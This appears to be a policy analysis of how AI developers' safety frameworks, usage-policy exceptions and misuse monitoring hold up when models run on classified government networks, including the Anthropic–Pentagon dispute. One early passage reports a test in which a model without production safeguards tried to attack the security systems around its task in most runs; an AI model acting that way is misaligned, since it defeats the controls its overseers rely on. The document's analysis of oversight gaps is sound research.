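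The isolated network is the easiest control to assess. Someone who steals a commercial customer's password may be able to use it from another country, but to use the unit's model, an intruder would have to get into a guarded building or breach a network with no internet connection. An inspection at installation can confirm that the building is guarded and the network is isolated. It cannot confirm that the unit will never move the model or connect it to something else.

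Monitoring is harder, partly because the developer may see none of the activity. In addition, an attempt to write an exploit is suspicious on the commercial service but routine in a military cyber unit. Identifying misuse would require knowing which targets the unit had permission to attack, and those orders would be secret. The military could run the monitoring itself, but a security office that looks for spies and leaks would not necessarily notice an authorised operator asking for help with a biological weapon or using the model against the wrong target.

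Logs are useful only if someone independent of the people they record reads them. An inspector general or a court might do so after a complaint, perhaps years later. The safeguards for public users can stop an answer before the user receives it. Logs make it easier to investigate harm, but they cannot block an answer on their own.

The largest difference is in incident response. If a Daybreak customer abuses the service, OpenAI can end its access. The company's April plan also includes lower quotas, new identity checks and a move to a lower tier. On the isolated network, a contractual right to suspend the unit would depend on the unit's cooperation, because the developer cannot cut off access remotely. A fix for a newly discovered jailbreak would also have to wait until someone physically brought it to the network. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to identify and fix such weaknesses promptly.

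Anthropic could have tried to pass its old test with vetting and secure access alone, because the test required only a sufficient combination of controls. That might have worked against foreign spies and rogue employees. It would fail against misuse ordered by the unit's commanders, because the military performs all five controls and the commanders could influence several of them. Independent monitoring, or a developer with cleared staff and real power to suspend the service, would make the case much stronger.

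Vetting and secure access also do little to guard against a misaligned model. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the security systems around a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of cases. Astra never tried. Astra's result is encouraging, but Sol's shows how much can depend on safeguards unrelated to who operates the model.

### Vetting people and vetting purposes

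A developer can check who will use a model, what they will use it for, or both. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed "user vetting" as an example of a control but did not require the company to approve each purpose. Anthropic could have included purpose in its criteria for reduced safeguards, or used monitoring to detect improper uses. Version 3.4 refers only to trusted users. Neither version requires Anthropic to examine the mission of an agency that gets an exemption.

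OpenAI's framework comes closer to requiring a judgement about purpose. The company must be able to claim that the people with access will not use the model in a way that risks severe harm, and their identity alone cannot prove that. However, most of the framework's examples of evidence concern identity and past relationships. The claim also covers only harm in OpenAI's threat model, so a troubling purpose may not count against the claim.

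The Daybreak programme's terms are stricter than OpenAI's framework. Applicants must state their intended use, and a government member needs an approved defensive mission. Because these purpose checks come from the terms of one programme, OpenAI could supply the same agency under another contract with different purpose limits and still rely on trust-based access under its framework.

Security clearances do not fill the gap, because a clearance is a judgement that a person can be trusted with secrets, and a cleared operator may carry out any mission that commanders assign. Even an approved purpose can be hard to enforce once the model has produced something useful. An exploit that a government team writes to test its own servers will also work against a foreign ministry running the same software. To know how the exploit was used, the developer would need to track it after it left the model,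 which none of the trusted-user clauses requires.

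## Monitoring and reporting when the model runs on classified systems

Anthropic and OpenAI can screen requests on their commercial services, block dangerous ones and suspend accounts. On a classified network they may not see the requests at all, in which case nobody operates the safeguards that rely on monitoring use unless the government does.

### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Claude Gov has only a limited monitoring tool, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot block requests or affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Once a model is in place, the company cannot "access, alter,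 or shut down" it.

The government had accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage military systems, so Anthropic had an interest in stressing how little it could do. It had already told an appeals court in April that it could neither see how the Pentagon used its models nor shut them down, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The government had the opposite interest but did not rebut this evidence, so the evidence is unusually reliable for public information about a classified system. The risk scores could still be useful if an official reads them, though the order does not mention anyone who does.

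The Pentagon regarded developer access as a danger in itself. In a March 2026 memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim, but the fear behind it is a real obstacle to developer access. If a developer can remotely shut down a model to stop catastrophic misuse, it can also stop a lawful operation, and so can anyone who breaks into the developer's systems.

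Even asking how a model is used can cause trouble with the customer. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a defence software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The court could not tell from the record what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had confirmed that the company did not object to the use. Conversations with contractors are one of the few ways a developer can still learn what happens on a classified network, and staff will be less willing to have them if the customer takes questions as a sign of hostility.

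### What survives in each setting

The table assumes that the contract gives the developer no special access rights. Claude Gov belongs under "classified network" even where Amazon runs the cloud, because Anthropic cannot see into that cloud.

| Duty | Unclassified government cloud | Classified network | Agency holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse monitoring | Possible, if the customer lets the developer's tools run there | By the agency, its contractors or the developer's cleared staff | By the agency |
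| Jailbreak response | The developer and the cloud company can update filters or replace the model | A fix waits for delivery and government approval | The agency chooses whether to install a fix |
| Incident reporting | The developer may detect some incidents itself | The developer depends on the agency or on cleared staff | The developer depends on the agency |
| Public reports | Little that is secret | Test results, but few facts about use | Test results for the original model, which the agency may have altered |
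| External review | Ordinary reviewers can do it | Reviewers need clearances to examine the installation | Reviewers also need the agency's consent |

A case at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows how a developer can respond to problems outside classified networks. In 2025 the agency was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with partner companies and the government to fix it. But users have much more reason to complain when a model refuses legitimate work than when it is too helpful, so a developer that relies on customers' reports will hear mostly about excessive refusals.

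Jailbreaks are harder to fix on a classified network. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model and replace the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it for operations. Meanwhile, Anthropic may know from its public service that a jailbreak works but only be able to warn the agency. A government analyst might also find a jailbreak that works on the public product, and secrecy might prevent the analyst from telling Anthropic.

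The government's tests are a partial substitute for the developer's oversight. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. It only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The tests could show that a model is unreliable, but the court does not mention any check for whether the model would help with biological weapons or other catastrophic misuse.

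Incident reporting fails at an earlier step, because the company may never learn that an incident occurred. OpenAI's compliance document lists several ways the company may detect a safety incident: automated monitoring, employee concerns, user feedback, notice from regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform. On a classified network, automated alerts may never reach OpenAI, users cannot describe secret work on an ordinary support form, and the press would learn of an incident only through a leak. Employees can raise concerns only if they have clearances and some contact with the work. OpenAI has promised to provide such people for its Pentagon deployment. Elsewhere, OpenAI relies on the agency to report incidents voluntarily unless the contract requires it to.

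### Anthropic's former rule on third-party environments

Until February 2026, Anthropic had to document how a model that needed ASL-3 protections would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Among other things, it had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk of misuse was still acceptable, and set a schedule for reviewing that evidence. Without access to prompts or risk scores, Anthropic could not have done the review alone. It would have had to rely on evidence from the government, or argue under the trusted-user clause that other controls were equivalent.

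The security half of the rule raised similar problems. Anthropic had to plan audits of its security programme, including independent tests by expert attackers. For a Top Secret data centre, the government would have had to do much of this work or let outside testers do it.

The policy also required Anthropic to withdraw a model and replace it with a less capable one if the company could not meet the deployment standard, even with temporary measures. In the installations the court described, Anthropic could do that only with the government's cooperation.

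Anthropic was more pessimistic about releasing model weights. It warned in a footnote that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the required misuse tests in that case, because fine-tuning can easily remove safeguards. It gave a similar warning there about letting untrusted users fine-tune a model without moderation. Anthropic would still have needed to show what replaced the safeguards that a vetted agency could remove, even though such an agency is not an untrusted user.

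The rule was valuable mainly because it made Anthropic put its reasoning in writing. It probably applied to the Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov, but Anthropic does not appear to have published the documentation.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories. When it first announced a partnership with OpenAI, it planned to install the company's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer and move the machine to a classified network. OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the installation, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*.

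Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August 2025 the Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on the classified network. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and developing protections against biological threats.

Venado belongs to the laboratory, so the weights have to be on government hardware at least while the model is running. But the laboratory may not control them. OpenAI or Microsoft might, for example, encrypt the files so that staff could use the model but not copy or retrain it. The announcements do not establish who controls the weights, and they give no details of logs, misuse filters or OpenAI's access, so it is unclear whether Los Alamos belongs in the table's third column or its last.

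If the laboratory can retrain o3, OpenAI should have tested fine-tuned versions of the model, as it should when it plans to release a model's weights. If o3 was below the High level, OpenAI did not need to show that anyone was monitoring misuse on Venado, but it would need an argument of that kind for a more capable successor.

### OpenAI's security terms for foreign governments

OpenAI has set firmer conditions for OpenAI for Countries, its partnership programme with foreign governments. In the security terms, OpenAI promises "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its models, and nobody gets access without its direct approval. It also acknowledges that the risks of some advanced models under the Preparedness Framework may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". OpenAI will evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it.

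OpenAI does not name the models or the environments. Most of the terms concern theft and unauthorised access, so OpenAI may have meant data centres that a hostile state could penetrate. Still, it accepts that the setting alone can be a reason to withhold a model.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a similar statement about US agencies. A classified American network might be much better protected against spies, but it could easily fail the condition on personnel, because the government decides who gets a clearance. The Preparedness Framework supports applying the same reasoning to US agencies, since it requires OpenAI to assess how severe harm could occur in each proposed deployment. If monitoring by OpenAI is the only convincing safeguard for a model, the model should not run on a network that OpenAI cannot monitor, whichever country owns the network.

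### Government overseers in place of the developer

In its national-security principles of July 2026, OpenAI accepts that its visibility in highly sensitive environments "may appropriately be limited" and relies on others to oversee use there. It argues that a company should not replace lawful public oversight, but also should not deploy powerful AI where no appropriate person or body can oversee its use.

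OpenAI wants government officials with enough authority, expertise and access to oversee high-risk deployments. Where the risk warrants it, the company says, the customer should also have technical tools such as audit logs, misuse classifiers or AI tools for oversight. When there is a significant risk that people will defer to a system, OpenAI says it should design tools that make it practical for them to intervene or turn the system off. The Pentagon has objected to developers having an off switch, but that objection would not apply to one the agency controls.

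Leaving monitoring to people outside OpenAI is sensible and could satisfy the Preparedness Framework, which accepts monitoring as an argument for safety and does not require the monitors to work for OpenAI. But the monitors do have to act in time, and OpenAI needs to know whether someone is using the model to cause severe harm, whereas public oversight bodies usually check whether an agency obeyed the law.

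OpenAI would also need evidence that the monitoring works, because it has to measure how effective each safeguard is. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI offered democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. It will also help test tools for examining an AI system's inputs, outputs and use of other software. However, this plan may not give OpenAI the evidence it needs, because the participating institutions will control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials may see them.

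Keeping the findings from OpenAI protects secrets and prevents a supplier from supervising its own customer. It also stops OpenAI from using them to improve safeguards and future models, as the same announcement says it does with monitoring and incident reviews after deployment. An agency could solve much of this problem by sending OpenAI an unclassified summary, such as the number of serious incidents and the type of safeguard that failed, but the principles do not require it to.

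Outsiders may also find it hard to learn how OpenAI applies the principles. The company expects its decisions on particular partnerships to build up like case law, but it plans to share these precedents internally, as far as its legal and security obligations allow.

### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic may redact its Risk Reports to comply with legal limits on disclosure, including national-security restrictions and contractual obligations to third parties. It may also redact them to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and this list of reasons is not exhaustive. The contractual reason could be the easiest to apply too broadly, because Anthropic can choose whether to sign a confidentiality clause but cannot negotiate away the laws on classified information. An agency could use such a clause to keep unclassified facts about safeguards out of the public report.

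Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists. It also aims to give a brief reason for each, though often only in very general terms.

Anthropic's duty to disclose redactions covers only material that it put in the full report and then removed. The company promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, but it cannot lawfully show classified details to staff who lack clearances. Unless it has enough cleared readers, it will have to keep such details out of the full report, and it will then have no redaction to disclose.

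### Outside reviewers

External reviewers get a fuller version of the Risk Report than the public does. Anthropic may withhold information from them only where necessary to comply with legal prohibitions or protect its legal rights, such as its right to treat information as confidential. Sensitivity alone is not enough. A reviewer should therefore see most of what Anthropic withholds from the public as trade secrets, but not classified information unless the reviewer is cleared for it. It is less clear whether a confidentiality clause in a defence contract counts as a legal prohibition.

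Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, so an expert with a security clearance could review a section on a classified deployment. The expert could not publish classified information but would have to address whether any redaction was material to a disagreement with Anthropic. If the expert did disagree, the public would know that a qualified person had seen the evidence and rejected the company's conclusion, even without learning the details.

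The conflict-of-interest rules cover ties to Anthropic, such as investments or family relationships, but do not mention ties to the customer. An expert employed by the agency that uses the model might therefore qualify, even though the agency would have an obvious interest in a favourable review.

Anthropic must arrange a full review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. An agency's use of a model for hacking would not by itself require a full review, no matter how much of the report Anthropic had redacted.

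OpenAI's commitments are looser. If OpenAI decides that a deployment needs deeper testing, it will have third parties evaluate the model's capabilities "when available and feasible". It makes a similar promise about third-party testing of safeguards, if high-quality testers are available. On a classified network, the availability of testers may depend on whether the agency will clear them for access.

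### What the companies have published

OpenAI promises to publish its Preparedness Framework results only for "major deployments", a term it does not define. For these, it will describe the tests, the results in each field, its reasons for deploying the model and, if the model is above the High threshold, the safeguards. An installation with a few hundred users is minor by number of users but could be major if OpenAI considers what they do. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not promise in its framework to disclose each redaction.

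At least one published report has covered a model on classified networks. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included Claude Gov, but it contained little information about how well the government's controls worked.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a system card or safeguards report for a classified deployment, including the Los Alamos installation and the Pentagon systems covered by OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Anthropic could not have calculated a misuse rate for Claude Gov because the government keeps the risk scores.

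## Usage policies and their exceptions for government agencies

In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Neither use is a capability threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic based its refusal on its usage policy, which limits what customers may do with any model, even a weak one, whereas a safety framework limits what a developer may release without matching safeguards, regardless of the customer's purpose.

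### Two cases that separate the rules

Suppose an interior ministry uses a small language model to read millions of private messages and list the citizens who criticise the government. The model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids this use, because it bans tracking people's communications or associations without their consent and building tools to do so. Nothing in Anthropic's framework forbids it, and OpenAI's framework does not cover a model with no plausible chance of reaching its capability thresholds. A more capable model would need safeguards against misuse in biology or hacking, but those safeguards would not stop it from reading the messages.

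Suppose a government laboratory lawfully uses a much stronger model to design a vaccine against a likely biological weapon. The usage policy allows that purpose. But if the developer has removed the model's refusals and classifiers, a rogue employee or a thief could get dangerous help from it, and that risk falls under the framework. OpenAI faces a similar problem when it gives biodefence partners access to GPT-Rosalind.

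The second case works only if the laboratory avoids certain experiments. Anthropic also bans modifying or testing a pathogen to adjust its resistance to medical countermeasures, which a defensive programme might want to do to find out whether a vaccine would still work. Such a programme would need an exception to the usage policy as well as adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's documents distinguish between blocked requests and forbidden ones. Under the usage policy, a block by the real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation, so a vaccine researcher can trigger one innocently. A forbidden request can also go unblocked. When Anthropic introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections, the new classifiers blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They were not designed to detect other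 violations, such as forbidden uses by an interior ministry.

The same document shows one way usage policies and framework safeguards depend on each other. To get an exemption from some of the classifiers, an organisation needed a history of complying with the usage policy, and Anthropic would keep monitoring its compliance. A record of compliance thus served as evidence that Anthropic could safely relax a framework safeguard. That evidence is weaker for an agency whose contract has already removed some of the usage policy's rules.

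### The exceptions of June 2024

Intelligence agencies could do little of their core work under the public rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (effective 6 June 2024) banned tracking a person's location or communications without consent, which intelligence agencies do not seek from their targets. The policy also banned "battlefield management applications" and nearly all official law-enforcement uses. However, it allowed Anthropic to negotiate different restrictions with some government customers.

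The same month, Anthropic announced that it had written contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". It did not name the agencies, but it had just made two Claude models available to the US intelligence community through Amazon. The exceptions allowed "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

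All other restrictions stayed in place, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An agency could therefore use Claude to study a foreign propaganda campaign but not to run one.

The exception covered only foreign intelligence analysis, not operations. But the examples are milder than some of the work that category includes, such as finding out where a foreign general sleeps. Whether the ban on using weapons would apply to that work might depend on what the agency planned to do with the answer, which Anthropic would be unlikely to know.

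### What became of the Level 2 limit

Anthropic also linked these exceptions with its safety framework. It wrote that "at present" they applied "only to models that are at AI Safety Level 2", the baseline set of protections. Exceptions to rules about what a model may be used for therefore depended on how dangerous the model was, a connection that Anthropic's usage policy does not make.

The limit excluded no models at the time, because Anthropic did not deploy a model at Level 3 until it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections, but applied them as a precaution because it could not rule this out. It left open a return to Level 2.

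The exceptions are most naturally read as not extending to Opus 4, because a level in Anthropic's policy was a set of protections and Opus 4 had more than Level 2 required. Someone could still have argued that it was a Level 2 model with extra protections. Even without the exceptions, an agency could have used Opus 4 under the public rules, or under a new agreement that dropped the Level 2 limit.

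Claude Gov may not have conflicted with the limit when Anthropic announced it in June 2025. The announcement gave no safety level, base model or terms of use. However, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) dates the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov to March 2025, two months before Anthropic deployed its first Level 3 model. The earliest versions were therefore almost certainly at Level 2. Anthropic could also have built newer versions on Claude Sonnet 4, which did not approach the Level 3 thresholds in testing.

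By February 2026, the limit no longer matched Anthropic's practice. The main Claude Gov model was by then a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a Level 3 model. The following month, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, described an addendum to the usage policy in its existing government contracts. The addendum permitted the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Unless the addendum somehow excluded the main Claude Gov model, Anthropic was granting exceptions for a model above Level 2.

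Anthropic does not appear to have announced this change, and its 2024 announcement still contains the sentence about Level 2. The words "at present" left the company free to change the rule later, so it did not clearly break a promise. But keeping the limit would have given agencies and other readers a simple way to tell when the exceptions had to end. Instead, Claude Gov came to have both deliberately looser usage rules and fewer safeguards, since Anthropic did not require biology classifiers for it.

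### The government clause in Anthropic's current policy

The current policy does not include the Level 2 limit. Its government clause allows Anthropic, in contracts with some government customers, to adapt the policy's restrictions "to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic may do so if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contractual restrictions and "applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms" that the policy addresses. The clause had the same wording in June 2024, so the Level 2 limit was never part of the policy.

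This wording gives Anthropic a lot of freedom. The clause lets it tailor any ban for any government customer, including a foreign one. This includes the ban on designing biological weapons, although international law would still forbid a state to develop them. Anthropic does not have to publish the contract or its reasons for judging the safeguards adequate, and the clause does not specify who at the company makes that judgement.

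The reference to "applicable safeguards" requires Anthropic to consider more than an agency's good intentions. But the clause does not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, and "adequate" is a looser standard than the "equivalent levels of assurance" that Anthropic's framework once required for trusted users. The clause does cover a broader range of harms, including privacy violations and censorship, which the framework leaves out.

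Outsiders can reconstruct only part of the addendum for Claude Gov. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the addendum removed some civilian restrictions but still imposed "broad restrictions" that would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court relied on declarations from Anthropic's staff for this finding.

In its complaint, Anthropic described a wider range of military work than in 2024. It said Claude Gov was less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis, and that Claude's defence applications included software engineering for "offensive and defensive cyber operations". In 2024, Anthropic had kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations". The two statements are compatible if a lawful government attack is not malicious, but Anthropic may also have widened the exceptions. It had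 a reason to stress how much it had done for the military, so the complaint may be a better guide to what Claude can do than to what each contract allowed.

The two uses that Anthropic refused in 2026 are also much narrower than those its public policy bans. The current policy forbids tracking even one person without consent. It also forbids developing or operating software for targeting or fire control. In its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic was prepared to drop most such limits. The public policy is therefore a poor guide to what a favoured agency may do.

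Anthropic's usage policy is a better guide for agencies that have no exception to it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* relayed a report that law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy, which suggests that Anthropic had not given them the same freedom as its intelligence customers. Anthropic rewrote its law-enforcement rules in 2025 but said in its *Usage Policy Update* that the new wording did not change what was allowed. The current policy bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute, but permits legal research by police and courts.

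### OpenAI's limits for national-security customers

In July 2026, OpenAI published principles that set limits for national-security and law-enforcement customers. They apply to current and future partnerships, including its existing work with the Department of War. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement and accountability, or attempts to evade the law or official oversight. The last category includes war crimes, genocide and the circumvention of elections.

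OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring within a government's own jurisdiction. It therefore might not cover a large programme that a legislature has authorised and a court supervises, and it does not cover mass surveillance of people abroad. OpenAI also bans some abuses without the "unauthorized or unconstrained" qualification, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights or fabricating evidence.

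For the use of force, "appropriate human judgment" requires people to make informed decisions about the conditions for using the system, including the type of target, how long and where it may operate, and the constraints on its use. It "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", so a commander could apparently authorise a drone to find and attack radar stations in a defined area for six hours without approving each strike.

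OpenAI adds that human judgement must be "meaningful in practice", because people may defer to a system or lack time to check it. It promises heightened scrutiny for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting, but does not exclude targeting work as a category. The rule's strictness will depend on that scrutiny, since OpenAI sets no minimum level of human involvement in a strike.

OpenAI's rules on decisions about individuals are stricter than its rules on attacks in one respect. They prohibit automated determinations that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance or arrest, so a human must exercise judgement over each arrest. In an attack on a type of target, a human may exercise judgement only before the system selects a particular target. If the target were an identifiable person, both rules could apply, and OpenAI does not explain which would prevail.

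OpenAI's announcement described the restrictions in its Department of War agreement as "consistent with" the principles. One restriction bars anyone from using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. On its face, this is stricter than a principle that permits some autonomous attacks, so the principles are better read as minimum restrictions that a contract can tighten.

| Use | Anthropic's public policy | Anthropic's exceptions, June 2024 | OpenAI's principles |
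|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Forbidden if it tracks people without consent | Allowed for selected agencies | Not excluded as a category |
| Mass surveillance at home | Forbidden | Still forbidden | Excluded if unauthorised or unconstrained, or if it serves certain abuses |
| Help with military targeting | Forbidden | Ban on the use of weapons remains | Possible, with heightened scrutiny |
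| Hacking foreign systems | Forbidden without the owner's permission | Forbidden if "malicious" | Not excluded as a category |

OpenAI also uses the principles to decide which governments to work with, a subject its Preparedness Framework does not address. The company gives the United States a special role as its home country and expects to prioritise important American allies. It will also consider a government's democratic character, respect for human rights and strength of oversight, as well as the risks of the proposed deployment, so an alliance alone is not enough. If a partner repeatedly acts against the principles, OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end the partnership.

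### Precedent without a public record

OpenAI expects to build up "case law" under its principles through a set internal process that produces recommendations on national-security and law-enforcement opportunities. Each recommendation will become a precedent for later ones, and OpenAI may change the principles as it learns from the recommendations.

This is a reasonable way to handle terms as vague as "appropriate". A ruling on one targeting system would give staff a firmer standard for judging the next. But case law constrains judges partly because they publish their reasons, which lawyers can cite in later cases. OpenAI's precedents will stay inside the company, so a customer or critic could not show that it had treated two similar agencies differently.

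The principles also do not specify who makes the recommendations, who can reject them, or whether anyone can appeal. OpenAI consulted widely when it wrote the principles. David Kris, a national-security expert, helped run the process and gave independent advice, and the company held listening sessions with employees. These steps are evidence of careful drafting, but they do not establish an independent check on later decisions.

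Neither the principles nor the announcement mentions the Preparedness Framework. The principles call for technical safeguards but don't refer to capability thresholds or Safeguards Reports. Since the principles are not presented as a replacement for the framework, both should apply to the same partnership. A targeting contract that satisfies the principles would still need a Safeguards Report if the model were at the High level and no existing report covered the risks.

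Staff could mistake approval under one document for approval under both. Someone reviewing a biodefence project under the principles would see a lawful agency, a democratic government and a purpose that benefits people, but those facts don't show whether the model's weights are secure or its misuse safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group should consider those questions under the framework, but the principles do not require anyone to refer the project to the group.

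### Google's removed pledge

Google once limited the uses of its AI by promising not to do certain work itself. In its 2018 AI principles, it ruled out weapons and any other technology meant mainly to injure people or directly help someone do so, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*. It also ruled out technology for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025).

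Google removed both promises on 4 February 2025. In the new text, Google calls for appropriate human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together (Fortune, 2025).

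In his *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, US Senator Markey objected that Google's new commitment to pursue AI responsibly was vague. His criticism is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. The old surveillance promise already depended on international norms, so the new reference to international law and human rights partly overlaps with it. The old weapons promise ruled out a whole category of work, including work on lawful weapons. Under the new text, Google can help build a lawful weapon if it considers the human oversight appropriate.

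The thresholds in Google DeepMind's safety framework cover dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model could guide an ordinary missile without reaching any of them, so specific limits on that kind of government work have to come from Google's terms of service or its contract with the agency.

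## The Pentagon contracts and the terms that govern them

A contract can limit how a government uses a model, and can also give the developer the access it needs to run safeguards on the government's network. The known terms of the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deal mostly with permitted uses. The early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about two prohibited uses, and neither side appears to have relied on a capability threshold.

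### The four awards of July 2025

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to the four companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" for warfighting, intelligence and office work (CDAO, 2025). In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

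Each award was a two-year Other Transaction Agreement, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD's Biggest AI Deal Yet*. These agreements let the department pay for prototypes without following most of its normal procurement rules. The journalist Poulson has criticised the agreements for becoming less transparent. Mathews (2025) reported in Fortune that xAI also joined a federal purchasing schedule, which let every government office buy its products.

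The announcement set out no safety terms. CDAO praised the companies' work on the risks of frontier AI but did not mention a safety framework. Officials were also reluctant to discuss testing. Shanahan, who had led one of the office's predecessors, told DefenseScoop that officials should have acknowledged more plainly that they were working, or would work, with the four companies to understand how each tests its models.

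More detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to automated decision-making and warfighting. All four agreements provide for the company and the department to exchange information. Biddle does not report that the contracts mention any company's safety framework, but the government heavily redacted many of the pages, so this is only weak evidence that they don't.

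A contract that doesn't mention a developer's safety framework would not free the developer from it, but the omission becomes a problem when the developer needs the customer's help to comply. For example, if OpenAI's argument that a model is safe depends on misuse logs from a network it does not run, OpenAI needs a right to see those logs, or at least to receive reliable reports on them.

Anthropic restricted military uses of Claude when it won its award, and the department did not treat those restrictions as a security risk. While they were in force, a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the department's work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations,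 a military use for which both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have capability thresholds.

### The demand for any lawful use

The dispute grew out of discussions in autumn 2025 between the department and Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Such a term, known as an any-lawful-use clause, leaves the law as the only limit on what the customer may do. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

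On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael were meanwhile exchanging emails and draft wording. Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger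 to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

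Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic's case was partly technical. In his emails, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented both limits as based on the company's knowledge of its own models, and wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's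 expertise in running operations.

The company also argued that giving up the restrictions would undermine its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

More reliable models would weaken the technical objection to autonomous weapons, and Amodei's public statement allowed for this by referring to what "today's technology" can do safely. But better models would also make mass surveillance easier, which would strengthen Anthropic's main objection to it unless the law changed.

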